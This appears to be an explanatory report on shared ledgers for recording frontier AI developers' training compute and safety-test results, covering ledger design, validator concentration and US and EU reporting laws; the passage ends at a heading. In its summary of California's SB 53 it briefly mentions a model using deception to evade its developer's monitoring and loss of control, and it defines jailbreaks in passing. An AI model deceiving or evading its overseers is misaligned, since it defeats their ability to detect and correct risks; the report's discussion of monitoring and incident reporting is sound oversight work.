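# Permissioned and permissionless ledgers for recording AI training compute and safety tests across competing developers

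## What does it mean to control who may append to a shared ledger?

A ledger is a record to which people add entries in order. Nobody should be able to change or remove an entry without others noticing. In most cases, one institution keeps the ledger and everybody else trusts it, as with a bank's record of its customers' balances or a land registry's record of titles. A shared ledger serves organisations that want a common record but don't all trust any one institution to keep it. The best-known kind is the blockchain, the design behind Bitcoin and other digital currencies, in which many computers hold copies of the record and follow the same procedure for adding to it.

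Designers sort these ledgers by who may add to them. Anyone may help extend a permissionless ledger without approval. In a permissioned ledger, a governing body decides who may take part. If a group of organisations makes that decision together, it is a consortium ledger.

Competing AI developers would face this choice if they agreed, or if governments required them, to keep a common registry of their largest training runs (the long computations that produce a model) and their safety tests. In compute reports, a developer would state how much computing it used for a run or over a period. In safety-test reports, a developer or an outside evaluator would state which tests a model underwent and the results. Each company would want its rivals' entries to be permanent, but might later want to change or remove its own. Published work on ledgers deals mostly with money and supply chains, so applying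 it to AI reports requires extrapolation.

The underlying problem predates Bitcoin. In *Computer Systems Established, Maintained and Trusted by Mutually Suspicious Groups*, Chaum (1982) set out to design computers that organisations could all rely on without relying on one another. One of his examples was the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has to keep its member states' reports secret. Another was an industry association that compiles statistics from its members' confidential figures. An AI registry would be much like such an association.

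### Hashes, signatures and chains

A hash is a short fixed-length fingerprint of data that changes if the data changes. A common hash function, SHA-256, turns an input of nearly any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018) gives the hashes of the single characters "1" and "2", which begin 6b86b273 and d4735e3a. Anyone with the same input gets the same hash, but nobody can feasibly work back from a hash to an unknown input, or find two inputs that share a hash. Such pairs must exist, because there are more possible inputs than hashes, but finding one would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts. Yaga and colleagues estimate that this would take the whole Bitcoin network, at its 2015 speed, some 36 trillion years.

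A digital signature ties data to the holder of a key. *A Tour of Emerging Cryptographic Technologies* (Garfinkel, 2021) explains that each party has a secret private key and a matching public key, which it announces. A party uses its private key to produce a signature for a piece of data. Anyone with the public key, the data and the signature can then run a check, which succeeds only if the signature came from that data and the matching private key. If one digit of a signed compute report is changed, the check fails. The check doesn't reveal which company holds the key, so somebody has to vouch for that, and whoever does so for a registry already has some control over the registry.

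To see how a chain of hashes works, suppose that three developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, each file one report. Every entry contains a report and the hash of the entry before it. The hashes below are invented and four characters long to keep them readable.

| Entry | Report | Stored hash of previous entry | Own hash | Own hash after a full rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alder: training run, 5 × 10²⁵ operations | none | 7c1e | e5f8 |
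| 2 | Birch: training run, 2 × 10²⁵ operations | 7c1e | a94b | 19c6 |
| 3 | Cedar: dangerous answers in 3 of 40 tests | a94b | 30d2 | b770 |

Alder now changes the 5 in its figure to a 1. The hash of entry 1 becomes e5f8, but entry 2 still contains 7c1e, so any reader who recomputes the hashes finds a broken link. Alder can repair the link by writing e5f8 into entry 2. That changes entry 2's hash to 19c6 and breaks the link to entry 3, which Alder can repair in the same way. The whole chain is then consistent again, but its final hash is b770 instead of 30d2.

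Anyone who noted the old final hash, 30d2, will detect this rewrite, even without a copy of the ledger. As Garfinkel points out, knowing the most recent link is enough to expose tampering anywhere before it. Signatures may also expose the rewrite, depending on what the companies signed. Alder can re-sign its own altered report with its own key, but if Birch signed its report together with the stored hash 7c1e, Alder cannot produce a Birch signature for the new version. If Birch signed only the text of its report, its old signature remains valid and doesn't expose the rewrite. In that case, nobody can detect the rewrite if Alder holds the only copy of the ledger and nobody noted 30d2.

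Working systems gather many records into a block and chain the blocks, but they use the same principle, which Garfinkel traces to papers that Haber and Stornetta wrote in the early 1990s. People who kept something to compare the chain with can detect alteration, but the chain doesn't prevent it. The chain also doesn't determine who writes entry 4, or which entry 4 counts if Birch and Cedar each add one at the same moment.

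A registry meant to last for decades must also stay secure after its original cryptography can be broken. In a paper for a workshop on ledgers, the US standards institute NIST (2026) warned that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could derive private keys from public ones. Anyone with such a computer could sign reports in Birch's name. Old entries would be safer than new ones, because a forger would still have to match hashes that outsiders had recorded years earlier.

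### Three policies and four kinds of ledger

*On the Origins and Variations of Blockchain Technologies* (Sherman, Javani and colleagues, 2018) groups the rules that hashes and signatures leave open into three policies. The access policy determines who may read the ledger. In an AI registry, it might let the public see that a report exists but let only regulators open it. The control policy determines who takes part in extending the ledger and how new entries are added. It might name six companies and require four of them to sign each entry. The consensus policy determines which version counts when versions conflict, for example when two different entries are both numbered 412.

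Ledgers fall into categories according to their control policy, and Sherman and colleagues take these categories from *Blockchain Consensus Protocols in the Wild* (Cachin and Vukolić, 2017). In a permissioned ledger, a body identifies and controls who may update the record and who may issue transactions (submissions to the ledger, which here would be reports). A private ledger is a permissioned ledger controlled by one organisation, and a consortium ledger is one controlled by a group. In a permissionless ledger, anyone can potentially append, and the consensus policy must determine which of several competing continuations is valid. Because one person could pose as thousands, permissionless ledgers make participation expensive, for instance by requiring large amounts of computation.

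A permissioned registry can set who may append entries and who may read them almost independently. Yaga and colleagues note that such a ledger may let everyone read or only a few. On a permissionless ledger, anyone may publish entries, so anyone can read them. Encryption can still hide what an entry means, as in the digital currency Zerocash, which Wüst and Gervais cite in *Do you need a Blockchain?*, but it requires heavy computation. Rival companies deciding who may extend the ledger may therefore also be deciding who can see their reports.

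### Four roles in an AI registry

Sherman and colleagues find four roles in every blockchain, whether or not its designers name them. Watchers passively read and check the ledger. Doers do the work of running it, including serving its contents to others. Executives sign new blocks or otherwise attest to them. Czars change who the Executives are and what rules they follow. The table shows how Sherman and colleagues assign these roles in two existing systems, alongside a possible AI registry. Hyperledger Fabric is a platform for building permissioned ledgers, and its "peers" are the members' computers.

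| Role | Bitcoin | Hyperledger Fabric | AI registry (possible holders) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watchers: who reads? | Nodes | Peers | Regulators, rival developers, insurers, the public |
| Doers: who operates? | Full nodes, which store the whole chain | Peers | A hosting firm, a standards body, the developers' own staff |
| Executives: who signs? | The winner of each round of computation | Endorsing peers | The developers, a regulator, or several national institutes |
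| Czars: who changes the rules? | The core developers of the software | Endorsement policies | A board of members, a ministry, a treaty body |

People tend to forget the last row. Sherman and colleagues observe that a group of programmers maintains the software that implements Bitcoin's policies, although many people think of Bitcoin as free of central control. Anyone can potentially join that group, so control remains more dispersed than in a ledger with a single owner. In a third system, the currency Dash, a quorum of "master nodes" acts as Czar, and anyone may run a master node for a stake of 1,000 Dash.

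An AI registry could give these roles to one party or divide them among several. A regulator that runs its own log is Doer, Executive and Czar, and everyone else can only observe. Six developers who must sign entries jointly share the Executive's power. But if a board on which three of them sit can expel signers by majority vote, much of that power belongs to the board. Anyone comparing proposals should therefore identify the Czars early.

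The table has no row for whoever submits the reports, the party that matters most in an AI registry.

### Filing a report and validating an entry

A filer may submit reports for inclusion, while a validator orders and confirms entries, which is roughly the Executive's job. One company can do both, but the technology doesn't require it. A filer can lie or keep silent, and signatures don't prevent either. A validator can delay a report or leave it out, and with enough other validators it can sign a second, conflicting version of the record. It cannot alter a report in the filer's name, because the filer's signature would not match the altered report.

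The word "validate" can mislead here. Validators check that a submission has the right form and a valid signature, and they assign it a place in the order. They don't verify that Alder's run actually took 5 × 10²⁵ operations.

The question "who may append?" conflates submitting entries with deciding which version of the ledger is valid, and so does the literature. For Cachin and Vukolić, a ledger is permissionless when anyone can use it, submit transactions to it (and pay the fee), and join the process that decides which version is valid. People call a ledger permissioned if it restricts any of these. Cachin and Vukolić write that permissioned systems have means to identify the parties that update the record, and "often" also control who submits transactions. The summary by Sherman and colleagues omits the "often" and describes a permissioned ledger as controlling both. *From Permissioned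 to Proof-of-Stake Consensus* (2025) distinguishes the two kinds of ledger only by whether the machines running the protocol are a known, fixed set or can join and leave freely, so its distinction doesn't cover who may submit.

Wüst and Gervais define "writer" most narrowly, reserving it for participants in consensus. They class everyone else as a "reader", including those who create transactions. Under their definition, a developer that files compute reports but takes no part in consensus is a reader.

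NIST's recent comparison of permissioned and permissionless blockchains states that in a permissioned blockchain, users who take part in consensus are known or verifiable, but those who submit transactions "might not be verified". On the previous page, NIST writes that permissionless blockchains restrict who may read or write. This seems inconsistent with the comparison, and "permissionless" is probably a mistake for "permissioned".

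Once filing and validating come apart, a registry has four possible arrangements.

| | Closed validation | Open validation |
|---|---|---|
| **Closed filing** | Six developers file, and the same six validate | A program on a public blockchain accepts only reports that carry a listed company's signature |
| **Open filing** | Six known bodies validate; any laboratory, evaluator or employee may file | Anyone files and anyone validates, as in Bitcoin |

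A body decides something about admission in three of these four, so a developer can learn very little from the word "permissioned" about what its own position would be.

Ledgers that let anyone submit records but restrict who validates them are an ordinary design. Yaga and colleagues state that a permissioned network may accept transactions from anyone. This is attractive for AI reporting because an outside evaluator or a worried employee could file a test result that the developer would have preferred to withhold. But submission doesn't guarantee inclusion. NIST notes that the entities controlling a permissioned chain can in principle block transactions. If the validators are the developers, the evaluator needs the cooperation of the companies that the report embarrasses, unless a rule requires them to include every well-formed report and someone can detect violations.

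The reverse arrangement, a permissioned registry on a permissionless chain, is easy to build. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain and run by the computers that maintain it. Such a program could keep a list of public keys, one for each developer, and reject any report that isn't signed with a listed developer's key. Strangers would order and confirm the accepted entries without needing to know anything about AI training. Whoever can edit the list controls who may write to the registry. Outsiders could still write elsewhere on the chain, but their entries wouldn't appear in the registry.

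A statute that requires a company to file records does not by itself give the company a say over what enters the ledger. The validators of an AI registry, who decide what enters, need not be AI companies.

### Chaum's vaults

The labels "permissioned" and "permissionless" leave out much of what matters in the system that Chaum devised in 1979 and specified in detail in his 1982 dissertation. Its basic unit is the vault, a processor and its memory inside a small safe-like container, which erases its own contents if anyone tries to open it. A new vault generates a pair of keys inside the container and displays only the public one, so its signature shows that this particular machine handled an entry. Sherman and colleagues describe a network in which each vault signs, records and broadcasts every transaction it processes, and a checksum chains the whole history together. The design lacks a way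 to reach agreement over unreliable connections, but later systems add one.

Chaum assumed that people would still govern the vaults, through three levels of trustees that he compared to a corporation's officers, directors and stockholders. Level 1 runs the system from day to day. Level 2 sets policy and decides which new vaults to use. Level 3 can restore everything after a disaster; for a bank's system, Chaum suggested, it might consist of the bank's customers, with a two-thirds majority needed to act. Sherman and colleagues derive their Doers, Executives and Czars from these levels, but the roles match only loosely. Their Czars choose vaults and set policy, which Chaum assigned to level 2. In Chaum's design, a network of vaults can also constrain the trustees by requiring advance notice of changes that affect security, such as the keys of new vaults, and by recording every restart. An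 AI registry could adopt the notice requirement without special hardware by letting rule changes take effect only after a period of public notice.

Chaum imagined building each vault in an unusual way, at a public event in a warehouse full of identical chips, each with a serial number. Workers would make the circuit board in front of anyone who wanted to watch. Somebody would throw dice to pick each chip, and a worker would take it from its place and mount it, until the board was complete and the vault was closed. Sceptics could pick further chips and test them to destruction. If a saboteur had rigged 100 of 1,000 chips, the dice would pick a rigged one a tenth of the time, but fifty destructive tests, if they could recognise a rigged chip, would have less than a 1% chance of finding none.

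Because of this ceremony, Sherman and colleagues argue that the system falls neatly into neither category. Level 2 trustees authenticate each vault's public key, which makes the system look permissioned. Yet the public can also authorise a vault through the ceremony, independently of any trustee, and that is the opposite of having to trust a private ledger's owner. They call the result "publicly permissioned". (Wüst and Gervais use almost the same phrase, "public permissioned", for something else: a permissioned ledger that anyone may read.)

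By the definitions above, the vault network is still permissioned, since level 2 decides which vaults join. But the ceremony lets outsiders inspect the validators, which neither "permissioned" nor "permissionless" describes. Being able to inspect validators may matter more to AI developers than being admitted as one. A company that can't or doesn't want to be a validator could still send an engineer to watch the ceremony.

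Chaum also described a second way to build the vault, which suits a few rivals better than a large group. Each group supplies some of the modules, and the design combines them so that if at least one group's modules are sound, the vault either works properly or doesn't work at all. In the simple case of random-number generators, the vault adds all their outputs bit by bit, and the sum is unpredictable if even one generator is sound. Chaum acknowledged that any supplier can disable the vault by supplying a malicious module. If six AI companies built their validators this way, five of them working together could not corrupt the registry, though any one could stop it.

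## What would developers report, and who receives such reports today?

No law sets a standard form for compute or safety-test reports. The fields suggested here combine those in existing laws and proposals with those a reader would need to compare different companies' entries.

### The compute report

Suppose that Birch, one of the three developers in the earlier example, starts training a large model on 1 February 2027 and files a report every two weeks. Its third report might look like this.

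| Field | Birch's third report |
|---|---|
| Developer | Birch, with its public key |
| Model | Birch-7 |
| Dates | 1 to 14 March 2027 |
| Operations in this period | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Running total for this model | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Stage | Initial training |
| Hardware | 25,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic |

An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. A reader can roughly check the number of operations against the hardware field. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so they run well below top speed. At 40% of top speed, Birch's 25,000 chips would together do 10¹⁹ operations per second. Over fourteen days, or about 1.2 million seconds, that comes to the 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations in the report. The report has to state the number format because many chips do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit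 ones, so assuming the wrong format would make the estimate wrong by a factor of about two.

Legal thresholds apply to the running total. If Birch keeps up this pace, its total will pass the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations in its first report. It will pass California's threshold of 10²⁶ in its ninth, which covers the two weeks to 6 June. The stage matters too, because California also counts computing used to train a model after the initial run, for instance by fine-tuning it on selected examples.

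If Birch instead filed a single report at the end of the run, it would choose its figure knowing how good the model was and which thresholds it had crossed. With fortnightly reports, Birch puts most of its figures on record before it knows either.

### The safety-test report

In the earlier example ledger, an entry from Cedar read "dangerous answers in 3 of 40 tests". A regulator would need more detail to do much with it.

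| Field | Cedar's report |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | Cedar-5, with the hash of its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its settings |
| Test | 40 questions about making dangerous pathogens |
| Version of the test | Hash of the questions and the marking rules |
| Conditions | Safety filters off, one attempt per question |
| Result | 3 dangerous answers |
| Tester | An outside evaluator, which signs the report |
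| Date | 20 March 2027 |

A product name such as "Cedar-5" can cover many versions. Cedar might test one in March and release another in May after further training, and only the hash would show that the two differ. The test's version matters too, because dropping the three questions that the model answered dangerously would change the result from 3 of 40 to 0 of 37 under the same test name.

Test conditions can change a result just as much. If a model answers a question dangerously 5% of the time, one attempt will usually produce no dangerous answer, but twenty independent attempts have a 64% chance of producing at least one. Two developers could therefore run the same test on equally dangerous models and report very different results.

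The developer or an outside evaluator may run the safety tests. An evaluator that signs its own report is also a filer, so the registry needs a rule on whether evaluators must have the developer's permission to file.

### What the law requires in California

California's SB 53, signed into law on 29 September 2025, is the most detailed American law on this kind of reporting. The enacted text appears on the *SB 53* page of GovBuddy, a website that tracks legislation. The law covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations or begun a training run intended to exceed that number. Frontier developers are "large", and have further duties, if they and their affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

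Some of what developers write under SB 53 is public. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it releases a new model. The report gives the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any restrictions on use and a way to contact the company. Large developers add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. (A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.) Large developers must also publish a framework describing how they manage such risks, review it every year, and publish any material change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days.

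The transparency report doesn't have to state how much compute was used to train the model. Readers can infer that training took more than 10²⁶ operations, since the law wouldn't otherwise require a report, but they can't tell whether it took slightly more or fifty times as many unless the developer volunteers the figure. A developer also doesn't have to publish a report about a model it uses only internally, because the duty applies only to models released to third parties.

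Other reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that coordinates disaster response. A large developer sends the Office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office within 15 days of discovering it. Such incidents include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and a model's use of deception to get around its developer's monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

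These confidential reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Office will publish an anonymised, aggregated summary of incidents each year. It must also accept incident reports from the public, though it only has to review those from developers. In the terms used earlier, California has open filing with a single official recipient.

SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but the developer must keep the unredacted version for five years. The law doesn't require any proof that this version stays unchanged during that time. A developer could easily provide that proof by filing a hash of the full document on a ledger the day it publishes the redacted one.

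California's thresholds may change. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. SB 53 requires the department to favour definitions that outsiders can verify. Outsiders currently can't verify a threshold based on the developer's own count of operations.

### New York and the European Union

Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, credits California's SB 53 with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, with amendments that brought it close to SB 53. According to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, both laws set thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue, and they require nearly identical frameworks and transparency reports. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated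 at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at accredited universities. Neither law explicitly requires any particular safety test.

New York sets a tighter deadline for incidents. A developer must report to the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that a critical safety incident has happened, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. If the incident poses an imminent danger to life, the developer has 24 hours, as in California.

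The RAISE Act also contains something close to a register. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file with the Department. The statement gives the company's names and addresses, its major owners and three contacts. The company must renew it every two years, and sooner if ownership or other details change. The Department publishes a list of the companies that have filed, without the contacts, and divides the cost of running the programme among them. An outsider could learn from the list which companies belong in an AI registry, but not what they have trained or tested.

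The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring a compute report. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. A company planning a run of 10²⁶ operations knows before training starts that it will cross the threshold, so the two weeks can begin before training does. The Commission publishes a list of the models with systemic risk.

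Providers must also keep technical documentation of the computing used, the training time and the evaluation results, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay.

| Law | Threshold | Published | For officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Risk framework; transparency report at release | Incidents within 15 days; summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months |
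| New York, RAISE Act | The same, with a link to New York | Risk framework; transparency report at release; list of large developers that have filed | Incidents within 72 hours; disclosure statements |
| EU, AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | List of models with systemic risk | Notification within two weeks; documentation on request; serious incidents |

Birch's compute report includes the number of operations, which European officials can obtain but neither American state requires developers to report. Cedar's safety-test report goes beyond the American laws, which require summaries of risk assessments but not a hash of the model or the test. Incident reports, which have the shortest deadlines in both states, are neither compute reports nor safety-test reports, so a registry that held only those two kinds would have to run alongside the channels for reporting incidents.

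Under these arrangements, each report goes either to an official body or to a website the developer controls, not to a ledger that developers share. Rivals don't hold copies of the confidential reports, and SB 53 gives a developer no way to prove to outsiders that an agency has lost or altered one. Only people who saved an earlier version of a public report could catch a company that quietly edited it. An incident with a model used in both California and New York could also produce separate records in each state, with different deadlines and different rules for sharing them with other agencies.

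### The White House accord and the federal bills

Developers' commitments to the federal government have mostly been voluntary. President Trump's June 2026 order invited developers to give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models. The order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). In August, the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to clear up confusion about the rules for frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that smaller laboratories were unhappy about the secrecy.

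The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for artificial intelligence.) Its six corporate signatories are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's company, which some reports give as xAI and others as SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should set up:

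- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them too
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of the above

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that the companies agreed in early December to dates for the accord, which originally had none. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

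Under the accord, an auditor reports its findings to a committee of the audited company's own board, so there are six separate lines of reporting, each ending inside one company. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices. This group is probably the closest thing today to the membership of a consortium ledger, and it could agree on a common report format even if nobody builds a ledger.

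A federal reporting channel may come next. The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter on 15 October. This started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI, ending in mid-February 2027 (Gold, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, 2026). One of the task force's vice chairs, the defence official Emil Michael, is to build a system for laboratories to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other issues, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Like the state channels, the system would carry reports from each company to the government.

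*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three major bills on frontier AI before Congress, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Who tests the models | Distinctive provision |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
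| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Approval required before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Limits on how fast capabilities, or the inputs to development, may grow |

The FRONTIER Act has changed since its introduction in July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) summarised the original, which would have set uniform national standards for transparency, audits, incident reports and risk assessments to avoid a patchwork of state rules. The revised version wouldn't override stronger state laws, and neither would the other two bills. Developers could therefore have to report to a federal authority as well as state ones, which would strengthen the case for a single record that several authorities could read.

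The SAFE AI Act bears most directly on compute reports. It would let the Commerce Department's AI standards centre, CAISI, require companies to keep to limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Computing is the obvious input to limit, and CAISI couldn't enforce a limit without regular figures much like those in Birch's report. But most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues also say that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If so, the private arrangements between the White House and the companies already work more like a licence than the June order's wording suggests.

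### Earlier plans for a registry

The idea of a government register of large models is older than all of these laws. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and the results of certain safety tests to the Commerce Department. Those reports were closer to the two entries described here than anything in current American law. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

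*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposed that every national government keep a central database of frontier models. Developers would have to register a model before releasing it to the public. Each entry would include the compute used in training and afterwards, general information about the hardware, the amount and origin of the training data, the model's size, and the method and results of any evaluations. Twice a year, the developer would update the entry or confirm that it was still accurate.

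McKernon and colleagues modelled their proposed registry on those in other industries. The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, requires companies to register any substance they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year. AI laws similarly use a quantity of computing as a threshold. The proposed registry wouldn't license models or impose safety standards. Governments would enforce registration by fining developers that failed to comply and by requiring businesses that use frontier models to check that the models were registered.

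The proposal is for a confidential, government-run database. Governments would outsource as little of the work as possible, and rival developers would have no part in running it. It differs most from a ledger in how it handles the twice-yearly updates. A new figure can replace the old one in an ordinary database, whereas in a ledger the developer would file a correction as a new entry and the old figure would stay visible. A regulator could then see, for example, that a company had lowered its reported compute three times.

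No ledger shared by competing AI developers appears to be in operation, for either training compute or safety tests. The large literature on combining blockchains with AI consists mostly of designs, simulations and small prototypes. It mainly addresses other problems, such as tracing where training data came from, or coordinating training among hospitals and other organisations that can't pool their data. Some markets for computing time run on public blockchains and have real customers, but they record payments between buyers and sellers. A regulator could not use those records to find out what a frontier developer had trained or how it had tested the result. Evidence about how a shared AI registry would work therefore has to come from ledgers in other fields.

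### A registry with 216 entries a year

To compare designs, suppose the registry has six developers: Alder, Birch, Cedar, Dogwood, Elm and Fir. Each files a compute report every two weeks, or 26 a year, listing any large runs under way. Each also files 10 safety-test reports a year, which would cover two major releases with five tests each.

| | Per developer | All six |
|---|---|---|
| Compute reports | 26 | 156 |
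| Safety-test reports | 10 | 60 |
| Total per year | 36 | 216 |

Six is also the number of companies that signed the accord, but a real registry might include other companies or leave out Nvidia, which is mainly a chipmaker. The filing rates are assumptions. The total might be several times higher if outside evaluators filed their own reports or if developers tested every minor update.

Even then, the registry would receive only 216 entries a year, or one every 41 hours on average. If each takes up two kilobytes, a year's entries would total 432 kilobytes, less than a typical phone photo. Speed is hardly a constraint either, because the shortest deadline in the American laws is 24 hours, for incidents that threaten life, and incident reports would go through a separate channel. Almost any ledger design could handle this load, so the choice depends on other things, such as who could block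 one of Cedar's 36 entries and who would notice.

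## What would happen if anyone could append?

If the registry had no list of members, nobody could block Cedar's reports by refusing it membership. But there would also be no way to count the members, which would cause trouble as soon as they disagreed about what the record contains.

Computers that jointly keep a record usually settle disagreements by voting. Garfinkel notes that the most secure voting protocols keep the record correct if at least two-thirds of the computers follow the rules. Suppose the six developers used one of these protocols but let anyone open a voting account. If Elm opened two extra accounts, it would have three of the eight votes, more than a third, and could stall the registry. If it opened ten, it would have 11 of 16, more than two-thirds, and could approve entries alone.

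If anyone could append, one party could pose as many to gain extra votes, which is called a Sybil attack. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that without a central authority such attacks are always possible, except under assumptions about participants' resources and coordination that he called extreme and unrealistic. Permissionless ledgers have no such authority, so they make extra votes expensive.

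### Paying for influence

Bitcoin uses proof-of-work, which ties influence to computing power. Computers called miners race to solve a puzzle that depends on the previous block and can be solved only by guessing. The winner adds the next block and collects a reward in bitcoin. A miner with 10% of the computing power wins about 10% of the rounds, whether it uses one name or a thousand. The other computers check the new block and, if it is valid, build on it. If two miners finish at nearly the same time, the ledger briefly has two continuations, and the longer one eventually prevails without a formal vote. Garfinkel describes confirmation as partly social, in that people treat an entry as settled once enough blocks follow it, because removing it would mean redoing all the work since.

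Ethereum, the largest general-purpose public blockchain, uses proof-of-stake, which ties influence to money. Validators deposit, or "stake", ether, the chain's currency. A random draw, weighted by deposits, selects one validator to propose each block, and the others vote on it. A validator that signs conflicting versions loses some or all of its deposit.

Both methods also give miners and validators a financial reason to be honest. They keep their rewards only if the rest of the network accepts their blocks, and those who have invested heavily in mining machines or ether would lose money if a scandal drove down the currency's price.

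Ethereum would be very expensive to attack. Validators had staked 43.8 million ether by the end of September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Validators Hold Record 43.8 Million Ether as Yield Falls* (2026). That stake is worth about $73 billion at the late-November price of $1,659. To get a third of the votes, enough to stop new entries from becoming final, an attacker would have to stake another 21.9 million ether. That would cost about $36 billion, and buying so much would push the price up.

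A registry couldn't get this protection by starting its own public chain. If the chain used proof-of-work, whoever had the most chips suited to the work would add most of the blocks, and frontier AI developers have more chips than almost anyone. If it used proof-of-stake, its new currency would be worth very little, so a third of the stake would be cheap to buy. The registry would therefore have to use an existing chain, whose validators mainly protect other people's money.

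### Who validates on the large public chains

Anyone may mine bitcoin, but most miners join pools, which combine their members' computing power and share the rewards. The largest pool operator, the American company Foundry, doesn't mine itself (Fortune, 2026). Pools usually put a tag in the blocks they produce, such as "/F2Pool/". Analysts can use these tags to count each pool's share, as b10c (2025) does in *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025*.

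Foundry (26.6%), AntPool (21.0%) and F2Pool (16.4%) together produced 64% of Bitcoin's blocks in one week in about October 2026, according to Hashrate Index. Over a full year, the top three pools produced 58.1%, according to D-Central's *Bitcoin Mining Pool Centralization*. In a consortium of six equal validators, any three would have 50%, so by this measure Bitcoin is more concentrated than the closed registry it might replace.

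A pool's share overstates its control, because miners can leave a pool that abuses its position. But an attacker may not need a majority. Garfinkel cites research suggesting that honest miners may need to hold as much as 75% of the computing power, and Foundry's pool alone has more than 25%.

If the three largest pools only left Cedar's report out of their own blocks, another miner would include it after about three blocks on average, or roughly half an hour. To keep it out permanently, the pools would also have to reject every block that contained it, and anyone watching the network would notice.

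Ethereum's stake is also concentrated. One company, Bitmine, held 6.09 million ether on 22 November 2026 and had staked about 86% of it, according to EconoTimes' *Ether ETFs Record $592.7 Million Outflows* (2026). Bitmine's stake is about 12% of all staked ether. Lido, a service that stakes ether for its customers, had 32% in June 2022, when Fortune (2022) reported that critics saw a security risk. Four Pillars finds that Lido's stake has since doubled to 8.6 million ether, but that its share has fallen by more than ten percentage points because other investors' stakes have grown faster.

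### One report from filing to finality

Suppose an outside evaluator files its report on Cedar-5, which gave dangerous answers to 3 of 40 questions, through a smart contract on Ethereum.

1. The evaluator signs the submission with its private key, offers a fee in ether and sends it to a few computers in the network, which pass it on to others.
2. Each computer checks the signature and whether the account can pay, then adds the report to a backlog. Cedar's rivals can usually read it at this point.
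3. Every 12 seconds, one validator gets the chance to propose a block. It usually picks the entries that pay best.
4. Other validators check the block and vote for it. The report now has a place in the ledger, but a competing block could still displace it.
5. After two voting periods of 6.4 minutes each, the report can become final. To reverse it, validators with at least a third of the stake would have to sign conflicting votes, and they would lose their deposits.

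The whole process takes 12.8 to 19.2 minutes, according to Basis Desk's *Single-Slot Finality on Ethereum, Explained* (2026). Jones's *Ethereum's Four-Minute Finality Plan Could Cut Settlement Costs* (2026) reports that researchers have proposed cutting the wait to about four minutes. That would help companies that move money between chains, but a registry with 216 entries a year doesn't need the speed.

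Fees depend on how much work an entry requires, measured in units called gas. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) reports an average of 91,800 units for an entry that stores a single hash. That costs about 2.3 cents at late-November prices, so storing hashes of all 216 reports would cost about $5 a year. Under the paper's assumptions of a gas price 200 times higher and ether at $2,500, the total would be about $1,500. Publishing the reports in full would cost more, but the expense would still be negligible for frontier developers.

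### Anyone can claim to be Cedar

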